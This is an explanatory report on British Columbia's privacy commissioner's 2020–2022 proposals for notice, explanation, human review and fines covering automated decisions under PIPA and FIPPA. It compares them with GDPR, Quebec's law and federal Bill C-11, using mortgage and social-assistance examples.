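# British Columbia Privacy Commissioner's recommendations on AI and automated decisions in privacy law reform

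## The commissioner, the two privacy laws and how they are reviewed

The Canadian province of British Columbia has an Information and Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of the provincial legislature who oversees how businesses and government bodies handle personal information. Between 2020 and 2022, the commissioner of the time, Michael McEvoy, asked two legislative committees to recommend rules for automated decision-making, the use of software, including artificial intelligence, to make a decision about a person. Under his proposals, people would learn when software makes a decision about them, could ask for the reasons, and could take an objection to a person with the power to change the result. He also wanted the power to fine private organizations. Very little of this has become law. British Columbia's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2003), in the version current to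 10 March 2026, has no section on automated decisions.

That statute (PIPA) is the province's privacy law for the private sector. McEvoy also wanted changes to the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which covers the public sector. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) oversees both.

### What the two laws cover

PIPA came into force in 2004. It covers more than a million organizations, according to the OIPC's *General briefing for the Special Committee* of June 2020, including many that are not companies, such as charities, trade unions, political parties and strata councils, which run condominium buildings. The basic rule is that an organization may not collect, use or disclose information about an identifiable person unless that person consents or the Act makes an exception. Before collecting information from someone, it must disclose its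 purposes to them, "verbally or in writing". If the purpose is obvious and the person volunteers the information, the Act treats consent as given. Even with consent, the purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

FIPPA dates from 1992 and applies to more than 2,900 public bodies, including ministries, local governments, schools and universities. It gives the public a right to see government records and protects the personal information in them. A public body needs legal authority, rather than consent, to collect personal information. It has that authority, for example, when the information relates directly to a program it runs and is necessary for that program. In most cases it must also tell people why it is collecting their information.

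Both laws can apply to a single course of treatment. PIPA covers most doctors' offices and FIPPA covers most hospitals, so the law that applies usually changes when a patient goes from one to the other.

### What the commissioner can and cannot do

The OIPC investigates complaints, audits organizations, publishes guidance and comments on the privacy risks of planned projects. Mediation settles most disputes. In 2020 the office was receiving about 200 complaints a year under PIPA, and only a small share went to a formal inquiry. In an inquiry, an adjudicator decides how the law applies and issues an order. One case involved Surrey Creep Catcher, a vigilante group that used a decoy to lure people to meetings, filmed the confrontations and spread the videos on social media. The OIPC ordered the group to stop and to destroy the complainants' information.

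Most FIPPA cases concern access to records. The OIPC's *General briefing for the Special Committee* of January 2022 reports roughly 885 requests for review and complaints about access in the latest fiscal year, compared with 81 privacy complaints. It also reports 60 orders, which bind public bodies but can be reviewed by the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Since 1992, FIPPA has also explicitly empowered the commissioner to comment on the privacy implications of automated systems for collecting, storing, analysing or transferring information. The commissioner can therefore criticize a ministry's use of AI without a new law, but such comments are not binding.

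The commissioner's powers are weaker under PIPA than under FIPPA. The OIPC's *Submission to the Special Committee to Review the Personal Information Protection Act*, which McEvoy filed in September 2020, describes the gaps. Without a complaint, he could open an investigation only if he had reasonable grounds to believe that an organization was breaking the law, a condition that FIPPA does not impose. This condition is hard to meet when the suspected violation can't be seen from outside the organization. McEvoy believed that he could issue an order at the end of an investigation he had started himself, but some disputed this. PIPA also gave him no clear way to file an order in court so that it would have the force of a court order.

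The commissioner also could not punish an organization, even for a deliberate violation. The most he could do was order it to do what the law already required. Disobeying such an order is an offence, but the provincial prosecution service decides whether to prosecute. The commissioner has even less leverage when an investigation ends in recommendations. In 2019 the British Columbian and federal commissioners found that Facebook had failed to obtain valid consent before it disclosed users' information to an outside app. Facebook rejected or refused to carry out their recommendations, and a year later the dispute was before the Federal Court.

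Only the legislature can amend either Act. Commissioner McEvoy could draft a proposal, publish it and argue for it before a committee, but he had no guarantee of being heard while the government was drafting a bill. In 2022 he asked for a rule requiring ministries to consult his office on draft laws affecting privacy or access to information.

### Why consent and notice fall short

PIPA's protection depends on consent. A business tells a customer why it wants her information, she agrees, and her agreement limits what the business may do. By 2020 the OIPC thought this model of an agreement between one organization and one individual was badly out of date. People who need a dominant technology company's services have to accept its terms, and its privacy notice may take hours to read aloud and still be vague about purposes. A purpose such as "to improve the goods or services we or our partners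 may offer" could cover almost anything.

Software that infers new facts makes matters worse. Suppose a customer with a loyalty card agrees to let a shop record her purchases to improve its offers. A program later works out from those purchases that she is probably short of money, and the shop stops offering her credit. PIPA's duty to give notice applies when an organization collects information *from* the individual, but the program inferred this information instead of collecting it from her.

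The inference is very likely still personal information, since PIPA's definition does not depend on where the information came from. The reasonable-person test applies to its use, and the customer has a right to see her information and request a correction. But that right is little help if she doesn't know there is anything to correct. The OIPC's 2022 *Submission to the Special Committee*, on FIPPA, similarly says that automated systems in government create new information about people without their knowledge or consent, and with no assurance that it is accurate.

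The gap is wider at work, where an employer may collect information without consent if doing so is reasonable for hiring, managing or dismissing someone and the employer gives notice first. A job applicant whom a program screens out may therefore never have had the chance to refuse consent. People who deal with the government are in a similar position, because an applicant for social assistance cannot apply to a different ministry.

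In the OIPC's *Supplementary submission to the Special Committee* of February 2021, McEvoy still urged the PIPA committee to affirm consent as a core principle, and he criticized a federal bill for making too many exceptions to it. He meant his rules on automated decisions to supplement consent where it was failing. The present commissioner, Michael Harvey, has moved somewhat away from that position. Harvey, Kim and Boivin (2026), in *To build trust in the Information Age*, argue that people can no longer control their information as they once did, because organizations can now piece together things about them that they never chose to reveal. The three would keep consent as the starting point but rely on it only where it is appropriate and feasible. Elsewhere, the law would provide other grounds for using information, with stronger safeguards.

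### How a statutory review works

Each of the two Acts requires a special committee of the legislature to review it every six years. These reviews were McEvoy's opening.

A review starts when the Legislative Assembly appoints the committee, whose members come from all parties. For PIPA it did so on 18 February 2020, according to Steffi Tran's summary for the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. An election and then a new legislative session interrupted the work, so the Assembly appointed the committee again that December and in April 2021. The commissioner gives a general briefing early on, and the committee invites submissions from the public. The PIPA committee heard 43 presentations and received 57 written submissions, from bankers, insurers, marketers, lawyers and civil liberties groups among others. The commissioner submits detailed recommendations in the same consultation. His office administers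 the Act, which presumably gives them extra weight, but the committee doesn't have to accept them. The committee can also ask him for more information. McEvoy's supplementary submission partly answered its request for information on European law.

The committee then publishes a report with recommendations, which completes its task. Nothing obliges the government to introduce a bill, or the legislature to pass one.

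The government can also amend FIPPA without waiting for a review committee's report. The Assembly set up a committee to review the law in June 2021, and the government passed its own amendments, Bill 22, that November, before the committee had reported. The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association, an advocacy group, complained in its *FIPPA Special Committee Update* that the amendments had delayed the committee's work until February 2022 and cut it short. But Bill 22 also included several changes that the OIPC and the previous FIPPA committee had recommended, which shows that reviews can have some effect. McEvoy welcomed the bill's requirement to notify people of certain privacy breaches.

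Reviews of PIPA have not had the same success. Committees reported on the Act in 2008 and 2015, but the legislature did not implement the numerous changes they proposed, according to BLG's *Special committee recommendations to modernize B.C.'s private sector privacy law*, an article by a Canadian law firm. Some of the proposals were modest, such as both committees' recommendations that organizations tell people about privacy breaches and that the Act state that an organization remains responsible for information it passes to a contractor. BCCLA and BCFIPA's *BCCLA BCFIPA PIPA Committee Submission 2020* (2020), by two civil liberties groups, found no substantive amendment since 2003. That may be slightly too strong, since the Act's numbering suggests that the legislature later added a few procedural sections, on order at hearings and on contempt, though none of them affects the rights of individuals.

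McEvoy opened his September 2020 submission with this history. He blamed the "government's persistent failure to act" for the neglect of the earlier committees' work, and warned that PIPA's "entire relevance is now at stake". He wanted a wider mandate, so he had an interest in making this case. But the record supports his claim of inaction, and business groups such as the Insurance Bureau of Canada and the Canadian Bankers Association backed some of his main requests, including the power to fine.

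### The federal yardstick

His other argument for urgency was that PIPA has to keep pace with a federal law. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA, applies to commercial activity across Canada. The federal cabinet can exempt organizations in a province from it if the province has a privacy law that is "substantially similar". It did so for British Columbia in October 2004, for information that organizations collect, use or disclose within the province. Federally regulated industries remain subject to PIPEDA. A Vancouver bank that uses software to refuse a mortgage therefore comes under federal law, while a credit union there that does the same comes under PIPA.

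Losing the exemption would shrink PIPA drastically. By its own terms the Act does not apply wherever the federal Act does, so if PIPEDA applied again to commercial activity in the province, PIPA would withdraw from it. Businesses would have to follow federal rules, and the province would lose most of its say over them. (McEvoy asked the committee to recommend repealing the clause that has this effect.)

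In 2001 the European Union ruled that PIPEDA protected privacy adequately, which lets personal information flow freely from Europe to Canadian businesses. British Columbia never sought its own ruling. The EU raised its standard in 2018 with the General Data Protection Regulation, which includes a right to object to automated decisions and gives regulators the power to fine. If the federal government wants to keep the ruling, it has reason to strengthen PIPEDA, which would give British Columbia reason to strengthen its own law.

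The risk of losing the exemption has so far been smaller than McEvoy suggested. Federal breach notification rules took effect in 2018, and the exemption remained in place even though PIPA still had no such rules in 2020. The risk would grow if Parliament replaced PIPEDA, because the province would then probably need a new declaration under its replacement. A bill introduced in November 2020 would have replaced PIPEDA and required a new declaration, but it never passed. After the PIPA committee reported, BLG told its clients that they could "confidently predict" amendments soon, partly because PIPA had to stay substantially similar to the federal law. More than four years later, PIPA still let organizations give notice verbally, which McEvoy had asked the legislature to change.

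The rule may encourage delay, since a province that amends its law before Parliament has settled the federal one could have to amend it twice. The federal law is now unsettled again. Gittens, Poirier and colleagues (2026) reported in July 2026, in *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA*, that the federal government had introduced another private-sector privacy bill. Harvey and colleagues wrote in October that this bill, Bill C-36, contains changes that successive British Columbia commissioners have wanted for PIPA, including a duty to tell people when AI is making decisions about them.

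### The main documents

McEvoy's proposals and the committees' answers to them appeared over less than two years.

- **16 September 2020:** McEvoy files his main submission on PIPA, with twelve recommendations.
- **19 February 2021:** He files the supplementary submission, which compares them with the federal bill of the previous November.
- **June 2021:** The OIPC publishes *Getting Ahead of the Curve*, a report on AI in the public sector, jointly with British Columbia's Ombudsperson and the Yukon Ombudsperson and Information and Privacy Commissioner.
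- **6 December 2021:** The PIPA committee publishes *Modernizing British Columbia's Private Sector Privacy Law*, with 34 recommendations.
- **Between February and 7 April 2022:** McEvoy files his detailed submission on FIPPA. It was already online when he gave McEvoy's *Speech to the Special Committee* (2022) on 7 April.
- **June 2022:** The FIPPA committee publishes *FIPPA for the Future*, also with 34 recommendations. McEvoy responded on 8 June in the OIPC's *Statement from BC Information and Privacy Commissioner* (2022).

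## Proposals for private organizations: notice, explanation, human review and fines

Recommendation 4 of the OIPC's September 2020 submission would require an organization to tell a person that it will use "automated processing" to make a decision about them. If the person asked, the organization would have to disclose the reasons and criteria. It would also have to let the person take an objection to a staff member with "the authority to review and change the decision".

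### How the duties fit together

The organization would have to give notice without being asked, but individuals would have to request an explanation or a review. People rarely ask about software that they don't know exists. A rejected job applicant will usually assume that somebody read her résumé. McEvoy made the same point about complaints to his office in the OIPC's supplementary submission of February 2021. PIPA depends on people complaining, and without notice they "would have no way of knowing" that software was involved. He couldn't easily investigate on his own initiative, because he needed reasonable grounds.

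The phrase "will be used" suggests that notice has to come before the decision. That would give a loan applicant time to check her information or try another lender.

The duty to explain covers both the criteria the software applies in every case, such as income and debts, and the reasons a particular applicant failed. To give those reasons, the organization needs some record of what happened in her case. Recommendation 4 does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, or what happens when the organization regards its criteria as a trade secret or cannot itself explain the result. The federal privacy commissioner's office, the OPC, was more precise in its proposals for federal law. It wanted people to be able to understand the nature of the decision, the personal information behind it and the rules that define the processing. If trade secrets prevented this, the organization would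 at least have to disclose what type of information it used, why that information was relevant and how it was likely to affect the person.

The duty to hear objections is the most loosely worded. Read literally, it lets a person object to the *use* of automated processing, but the employee who hears the objection has power over the *decision*. Someone who objects before the software runs might want a human to handle her file from the start, which the wording does not guarantee. The employee also does not have to answer her, give reasons or act by a certain date. She would, however, gain access to someone who could change the result.

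### Europe, Quebec and the federal bill

McEvoy proposed a rule milder than a European law he thought too strict and stronger than a federal bill he thought too weak. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. McEvoy described this as a veto for the individual. He preferred a rule without a veto because he thought it would serve both aims of PIPA, which are to let people protect their information and to let organizations use it for reasonable purposes.

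The veto in Article 22 does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender could try to rely on the contract or ask for consent, but it would still have to let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. So for many commercial decisions, Article 22 is fairly close to what McEvoy was proposing.

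His model was Quebec's Bill 64, which the province's legislature was still considering when he wrote. It became law in September 2021, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Bill 64* (2022). The rule on automated decisions is now section 12.1 of the Government of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993). It took effect on 22 September 2023, according to law firm Fasken's guide, *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector annotated*. The rule applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing". The business must tell the person that it did so no later than when it informs them of the decision. On request, it must also disclose the information it used, the reasons, the "principal factors and parameters", and the person's right to have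 the information corrected. The person must have a chance to submit observations to an employee who can review the decision.

A Quebec business can therefore put the notice in the same letter as the refusal, which McEvoy's wording would not seem to allow. The bill may have been a little stricter when he read it, because the matching clause for public bodies in the National Assembly of Quebec's *Bill 64* first required notice "at the time of or before the decision", until a later amendment replaced those words. Quebec's rule lets people find out more than McEvoy's would, although PIPA already gives people a right to see their information and request corrections.

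Bill C-11, introduced federally in November 2020, would have required organizations to publish a "general account" of any automated system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions could have significant impacts on people. McEvoy feared that organizations would bury what people needed to know in a standard disclosure document. The criticism is fair because an applicant can't learn from a statement on a website that software handled her particular file.

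But McEvoy's account of the bill did not mention that C-11 would also have required an organization, on request, to explain a prediction, recommendation or decision to the person concerned, and to say how it had obtained the information it used. The two duties appear together in BCCLA and FIPA's *Joint Supplementary Submission to the Special Committee* (2021), by the two civil liberties groups that had written to the committee in 2020, and in the OPC's comparison of the bill with McEvoy's proposals. Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2020), in *Bill C-11*, a summary for members of Parliament, call the result a "right to explanation". The bill was closer to Recommendation 4 than the committee could have learned from McEvoy's account, though it still lacked individual notice and a person to hear objections.

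### A mortgage refused by software

One of McEvoy's examples of the harm was a lender's software refusing someone a much-needed mortgage. Suppose the lender is a Vancouver credit union, which is subject to PIPA, and the software rejects the applicant because her file still shows a loan she has paid off.

Under the current Act, the credit union has to tell her why it is collecting her information, but "to assess your application" would probably be enough, and it does not have to mention software. After the refusal, she can ask to see her information and learn how the credit union has used it. She may then notice the old loan and ask for a correction. But she has no specific right to learn that the loan was the reason for the refusal, and the credit union does not have to reconsider her application after correcting her file. She could complain to the OIPC that the credit union had relied on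 inaccurate information, but that complaint would not decide whether she should get the mortgage.

The table compares her position under PIPA with her position under each of the other schemes. The facts differ slightly in the last column, where a loan officer reads the software's recommendation and makes the final decision.

| Scheme | What she learns without asking | What she can get on request | How she can challenge the refusal | If a loan officer makes the final decision |
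|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPA today | Why the credit union is collecting her information | Her information and how the credit union has used it | No specific right; she can request a correction or complain to the OIPC | No change |
| Recommendation 4 | Before the decision, that software will make it | Reasons and criteria | She can object to someone able to change the decision | Unclear |
| GDPR | That software alone will decide, if an exception allows this | Information about the logic involved, under a separate article | If the contract or consent exception applies, she can obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Article 22 does not apply if the officer really decides |
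| Quebec | At the latest with the refusal, that software made the decision | The information used, the reasons and the main factors | She can submit observations to an employee able to review the decision | The rule does not apply |
| Bill C-11 | Only a general account in published policies | An explanation, and how the credit union obtained her information | No right to contest the decision | The bill applies |

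Under Recommendation 4, the applicant could ask for the reasons, discover the mistake about the loan and take proof of repayment to a manager with the power to approve the mortgage. Quebec's rule would get her to the same point slightly later. Under C-11, she could have obtained an explanation on request and then asked for a correction, but the credit union would not have had to hear her objection to the refusal. None of the schemes entitles her to the mortgage, and a manager who reviews the file could refuse it again for another reason.

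### Which decisions would count

Quebec's rule covers only decisions made "exclusively" by automated processing, so a business might try to avoid it by having an employee, such as a loan officer, approve whatever the software recommends. A regulator might well refuse to count approval without review as a human decision, but the loan applicant would first have to find out what the employee did.

C-11 avoided this problem with a broad definition, which covered technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", from simple rule-based systems to neural networks. The drawback is that this definition could also cover much office software, because it assists human judgment too.

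Recommendation 4 refers only to automated processing that an organization uses "to make a decision", which could mean either. McEvoy's comments support both readings. He used Quebec's bill as his model, but he also called C-11's definition useful, and then repeated his recommendation without adopting that definition.

McEvoy's Recommendation 4 also doesn't say how serious a decision must be for it to apply. The GDPR and C-11's "general account" requirement both set a threshold of significance, while Quebec's rule does not. He may have left it out deliberately, since he counted the threshold among C-11's faults. But taken literally, his wording would require notice before a program chooses which discount to show a customer. In the same submission, he warned that too many notices about privacy breaches would cause "notification fatigue", and he wanted them only where there was a real risk of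 significant harm. The same argument seems to apply equally to automated decisions, but he didn't extend it to them.

### Industry and civil liberties groups

The committee received the main responses on these points in July 2021, five months after McEvoy's supplementary submission, which had already addressed some of their arguments.

In *Special Committee to Review the Personal Information Protection Act (British Columbia)* (2021), the Canadian Wireless Telecommunications Association opposed putting any such rules in PIPA and doubted that privacy law is the right place for them. It quotes the technology lawyer Barry Sookman, who argues that such rules regulate a technology more than the use of information, and that their real targets are bias and inaccuracy. In his view, competition, consumer protection and human rights laws already deal with these harms, and privacy commissioners have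 little expertise in those fields.

This argument is stronger for bias than for inaccuracy. A privacy commissioner may be poorly placed to judge whether a hiring program discriminates against women, but privacy commissioners have long overseen the accuracy of personal information. McEvoy had presented his proposal as a complement to PIPA's existing duties on accuracy and correction. The mortgage applicant can't correct the false record until she knows that it affected the decision.

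If the province went ahead anyway, CWTA wanted narrower rules that covered only systems that could "materially impact" human decisions, with every duty limited to cases where the effect on the person could be significant. The association agreed with McEvoy that the European veto went too far, but it also opposed any right to challenge a decision. Federal privacy law already governs telecommunications companies, so CWTA's members had a less direct stake than most businesses. Their stake would become more direct if, as McEvoy wanted, the province repealed the clause that makes PIPA give way to federal law.

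BC Tech's *Special Committee review of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA)* (2021), from the province's technology industry association, does not address automated decisions directly. It opposes "prescriptive rules" in general and asks the province to exclude de-identified data from the definition of personal information, partly so that companies can use it for AI. McEvoy had already warned that modern technology makes it almost impossible to de-identify information completely, and that analysis of such data could secretly create new information about identifiable people.

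BC Tech's position on European law was less clear. In its brief, it complained that the GDPR has made survival more difficult for small companies. But its chief executive, Jill Tipping, told the committee on 7 July that technology companies have to comply with the GDPR anyway, so matching it would add no burden (transcript in Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, *Special Committee to Review the Personal Information Protection Act*, 2021). On automated decisions, her reasoning would favour Article 22, which McEvoy and the wireless industry both rejected as too strict.

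The civil liberties groups BCCLA and FIPA thought McEvoy's proposal was too weak. They wanted organizations to explain automated decisions without waiting for a request, and to disclose the weight they gave to each factor. They also wanted people to be able to object to a decision after the fact or, with limited exceptions, refuse to let an AI system decide about them at all. Any use of biometric data, such as face scans, in these systems would need explicit consent that the person could easily withdraw. The groups gave the example of hiring software that discriminated against women because the company had trained it on the résumés of managers hired over the previous decade, most of them white men. They noted that an explanation might not expose a bias like this, because some systems are too complex for anyone to trace how they reach a result. McEvoy had already rejected the right to refuse,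 but had not discussed automatic explanations or disclosing weights.

Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association also argued for the European approach at the 7 July hearing. She wanted people to be free of automated decisions without having to object, with exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions prescribed by law. People could still ask for a human to intervene where an exception applied.

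Andrew Wilkinson, a member of the committee, asked what would happen if 20 million taxpayers insisted that a human process their returns. McPhail replied that her proposal concerned private companies, and that few people would object to a system that got them their refunds sooner. She added that the law could require objectors to document their concerns. Wilkinson then imagined Amazon telling a customer who refused automated processing that her order would take three weeks instead of three days. McPhail answered that the right could apply only to decisions with a significant impact, which might exclude deliveries.

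Wilkinson's examples are a good argument against a broad veto but a weaker one against Recommendation 4, which would let Amazon keep using its software for everyone. Amazon would still have to notify every customer the software made a decision about, and have someone available to hear objections about late parcels. McPhail's threshold would solve that problem too.

### Fines and compliance agreements

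A duty to notify has little effect if organizations face no penalty for ignoring it. McEvoy called PIPA "largely toothless" because he could order an organization to comply but could not punish it. He argued that the damage has usually happened by the time he makes an order, and that the order does little to deter others. For example, a credit union that had hidden its software from applicants for years would only have to start telling them. According to CWTA, courts can fine organizations up to $100,000 under PIPA, but only after a prosecution.

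Recommendation 7 would let the commissioner impose an administrative monetary penalty, a fine that does not require a prosecution. McEvoy's office had been asking for this power since 2008. He told the committee that he would reserve fines for "the worst offenders and the worst offences", but the recommendation would allow one for any "non-compliance with PIPA". Unless the legislature added a limit, the commissioner would largely decide how sparingly to use fines.

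McEvoy proposed procedural safeguards for fines. The commissioner would have to follow due process before imposing one, the organization could ask for reconsideration, and the courts could review whether the process and the result were fair and reasonable. The model was the province's Lobbyists Transparency Act, under which McEvoy could already fine people in his other role as Registrar of Lobbyists. British Columbia's elections, securities and workplace safety regulators could also impose penalties. The lobbying precedent shows that his office could run a penalty process, but it is weaker evidence of how the office would handle a multinational company determined to fight a large fine.

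Under C-11, by contrast, the federal commissioner would have recommended a penalty, and a new tribunal would have decided whether to impose it. McEvoy wrote that this model "absolutely should not be followed in British Columbia", because a tribunal would add cost, delay and complexity for no good reason. The OPC also opposed the tribunal in the federal bill, and BCCLA and FIPA agreed that British Columbia did not need one. The usual argument for such a tribunal is that whoever investigates a case should not also set the penalty. McEvoy answered that reconsideration and judicial review would provide enough protection. But the reconsideration would presumably take place in his own office, which would leave the courts as the only outside check.

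The tribunal could have imposed a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of an organization's gross global revenue in the previous year, whichever was higher. The 3% limit would have applied to organizations with revenue above about $333 million. A company with revenue of $50 million could have been fined a fifth of that revenue. McEvoy thought PIPA would need fines to remain "substantially similar" to a federal law of this kind, but he named no figure. He suggested that the committee study other jurisdictions to find a range that was proportionate and still a deterrent.

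BC Tech objected to any maximum fine on the European scale. It pointed out that Quebec's bill had penalties of up to 4% of worldwide revenue in a province with less than 2% of the EU's population, and said this could drive companies away. But a fine scaled to British Columbia's market might be too small to deter a global company. BC Tech also wanted to tie penalties to actual harm. This would make the duty to notify hard to enforce, because people who never learn that software rejected them can seldom prove that the lack of notice harmed them.

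CWTA opposed giving the commissioner any power to fine and thought decisions on fines should stay with the courts. It argued that organizations that now ask the OIPC for advice about new projects would hesitate to do so if the same office could penalize them. This is a real drawback, but the bankers' and insurers' associations supported the power, and McEvoy said his office would continue to rely on education and persuasion wherever possible.

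Recommendation 8 might ease the worry a little. It would let the commissioner and an organization sign a compliance agreement, which a court could enforce if the organization broke it. The federal commissioner already had this power. McEvoy meant it for less serious cases, where an organization is eager to fix a problem once his office points it out. A credit union that had forgotten to mention its software could avoid a formal investigation by promising to rewrite its notices by a certain date.

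## Proposals for public bodies: explanations and traceable records

In June 2021, while the PIPA committee was still hearing witnesses, McEvoy published *Getting Ahead of the Curve*, a report on AI in government, with Jay Chalke and Diane McLeod-McKay. Chalke was British Columbia's Ombudsperson, who investigates complaints of unfair treatment by public bodies, and McLeod-McKay was both ombudsman and privacy commissioner in Yukon. The report contains most of what McEvoy asked of the FIPPA committee the next year, and much that he left out.

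### Fairness and privacy in the joint report

In Canadian law, fairness generally requires a public body that makes a decision about someone to give them adequate notice, hear their side, decide without bias and be able to justify the result to them. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher, so a doctor who may lose her licence gets something close to a trial, while a single inspector can decide on a building permit.

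The three offices concluded that machine learning makes these duties hard to meet. Sometimes nobody can retrace how a system reached its result, because the vendor keeps the workings secret or the model is too complex. The person affected then cannot make an informed appeal, and an ombudsperson cannot judge whether the process was fair.

The three offices' main example was the American case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to eluding police and driving a stolen vehicle. The Wisconsin court that sentenced him used COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from a 137-item questionnaire, and the company would not reveal how the program weighed the answers. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court held that Loomis could have checked the information that went into the program, and that the sentencing court had been free to depart from its assessment. The three offices replied that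 a judge who can't see how a program arrived at a score has little basis for deciding when to depart from it. They also cited a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, with findings that Loomis could not have discovered from his own score. COMPAS did no better than laypeople recruited online, and a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did just as well.

On privacy, the offices found FIPPA too weak in some respects and too strict in others. It does not require public bodies to be open about automated processing or let people object to the results. It also has no clear rule for software that creates new information about someone, a practice the offices regarded as a form of indirect collection. But FIPPA generally lets a public body collect only what a program needs. A ministry that has run a program for years without AI can hardly argue that the extra data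 for an AI system is necessary, even if the system would reduce fraud. The offices called this framework "highly-restrictive" and thought it might become impractical.

The evidence from British Columbia was thin. One example was the Civil Resolution Tribunal's online guide, which uses simple rules to give people legal information. In another, the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia offered to run facial recognition on its driver's licence photos to help police identify suspects in Vancouver's 2011 Stanley Cup riots. The OIPC found that the corporation needed a warrant or court order, so existing law was enough for that case. Neither example involved an automated decision to refuse someone a service. McEvoy wanted the rules in place before automated decision systems spread. He conceded to the FIPPA committee in April 2022 that they "may still be in the early stages", according to the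 transcript in the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *Special Committee to Review the Freedom of Information* (2022).

### What the three offices recommended

The joint report ends with eight recommendations. Those on transparency would have public bodies:

- tell people when an automated system makes a decision about them, and describe in understandable terms how it works;
- identify the staff responsible for building, maintaining, testing and overseeing each system;
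- use systems with a "robust and open" auditing function, and take extra transparency measures where the underlying data is proprietary.

The offices also wanted legislatures to amend privacy law to:

- give people a right to notice, to the reasons and criteria, and to object;
- put contractors under the same obligations as public bodies;
- restrict how automated systems process highly sensitive information;
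- shorten the interval between statutory reviews to four years.

For oversight, they proposed that the law:

- require an "Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Privacy Impact Assessment" for every existing and future AI program, which the public body would submit to the relevant watchdog;
- let watchdogs review these assessments, investigate alone or together, make binding orders, impose fines and publish their findings.

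Under the remaining recommendations, governments would invest in training and public education, and public bodies would commit publicly to a set of principles before their first AI project and use synthetic or de-identified data "wherever possible". The advice on de-identified data is hard to reconcile with another passage of the report, which calls de-identification an increasingly weak safeguard that legislators should phase out.

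### Recommendations 10 and 11

McEvoy proposed only part of this program to the FIPPA committee. The OIPC's *Submission to the Special Committee to Review the Freedom of Information* makes two recommendations on automated decisions. The office had made no proposals on this subject to earlier FIPPA committees.

Recommendation 10 is for the legislature to define "automated decision-making," but it includes no definition. The joint report had used a broad federal definition that, like the one in Bill C-11, also covers software that only assists a human. A narrower definition could give ministries the same loophole that businesses have under Quebec's rule.

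Recommendation 11 starts from three duties, modelled on Quebec's law, that McEvoy had already proposed for businesses: to give notice, to give reasons on request, and to let people object to someone who can change the decision. For public bodies, he added that the explanation must be "meaningful". The joint report had endorsed law professor Ignacio Cofone's definition of that term, which requires that people be able to understand either the elements of the decision or the rules behind the processing. A ministry could satisfy the second option with a general description of its system. McEvoy's wording is stricter because it requires the "reasons and criteria used".

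He also wanted public bodies to create a traceable record of how an automated system makes each decision that affects someone. He did not specify its contents, but the three offices had said that a good audit function should record the software version, each point at which the system made a decision or recommendation, and the law or policy behind it. It should also record changes to the system and any occasion when an employee overrode it. The version matters because if the vendor has updated the program since an application was refused, running the application again could give a different answer.

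The last part of Recommendation 11 covers cases where trade secrets or security classification prevent an explanation. The public body would still have to disclose the type of personal information it collected or used, why that information is relevant, and its likely impact on the person.

McEvoy argued that public bodies should be under "no less of an obligation" than businesses because people cannot choose which government processes their data. A borrower who distrusts one lender's software can look for another lender, while a person who needs a public service usually cannot go elsewhere. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since McEvoy had told the PIPA committee that people often have little real choice about dominant technology companies either. But if limited choice justifies these rights against a business, the case for them is at least as strong against a public body, where people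 have no choice.

A more serious objection is that public bodies already owe people fair treatment, and people who don't get it can turn to the courts or the Ombudsperson. About two years after the joint report, Chalke explained in *Implications and Challenges of AI for Parliamentary Ombuds Work in Canada* why that may not be enough. Someone who cannot find out which factors counted, or how much, has no basis for arguing that the decision was wrong, and an appeal body cannot assess her argument. The existing duty of fairness does not always require formal reasons. Recommendation 11 would therefore make existing remedies easier to use.

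When McEvoy appeared before the committee on 7 April, its members asked about fees, legal privilege and the publication of government records, but not about automated decisions.

### What sections 31 and 42(1)(g) already do

Section 31 of the *Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act* (FIPPA, 1996, version current to 3 February 2026) requires a public body that uses someone's personal information to make a decision directly affecting them to keep that information for at least a year afterwards. This gives the person a reasonable opportunity to obtain it.

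This rule works well enough for paper files. A caseworker reads the application, makes a decision and keeps the file, which the applicant can ask to see. With an AI system, the public body may not know which information the software used. It could keep everything, but the applicant would then receive many records with no indication of which ones counted against her. Section 31 also covers only her personal information, so it does not require the public body to keep the software's rules, the score that triggers a refusal or a record of the steps leading to the decision. The three offices noted that Yukon's new law extends the duty to other information used in the decision.

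Section 42(1)(g) gives the commissioner the power to comment on an automated system as a whole, but it gives no rights to a person whose application the system rejects. It also does not require public bodies to tell the commissioner that they are building such a system.

### A benefit refused by secret software

Suppose a woman applies for social assistance from a ministry that uses a vendor's software to compare applications with other government records. An old record lists her at a former partner's address, so the software treats them as still living together, counts his income and rejects her application. The vendor claims that the program's rules and weights are trade secrets.

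| | FIPPA today | Recommendation 11, full explanation | Recommendation 11, trade secrets claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she learn that software decides? | No right to know | Yes, before the decision | Yes, before the decision |
| What can she learn about the reasons? | Nothing specific; she can request her own information | The address record led the software to count her former partner's income | The ministry used address records, which help show who is in her household and can affect her eligibility |
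| Does she learn the exact rules and weights? | No | Perhaps, if a meaningful explanation requires them | No |
| Does she learn how often the software makes this mistake? | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Who can change the refusal? | Whoever hears appeals under the benefit program, if it allows them | An official with authority to review it | An official with authority to review it |

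The limited disclosure in the last column would still help her. Once she knew that address records mattered, she could request her file, find the old entry and ask for a correction. FIPPA does not say when the ministry has to agree, but if the ministry refuses, it must note the requested correction on her record. McEvoy's Recommendation 5 would require the ministry to make the correction if it had reasonable grounds.

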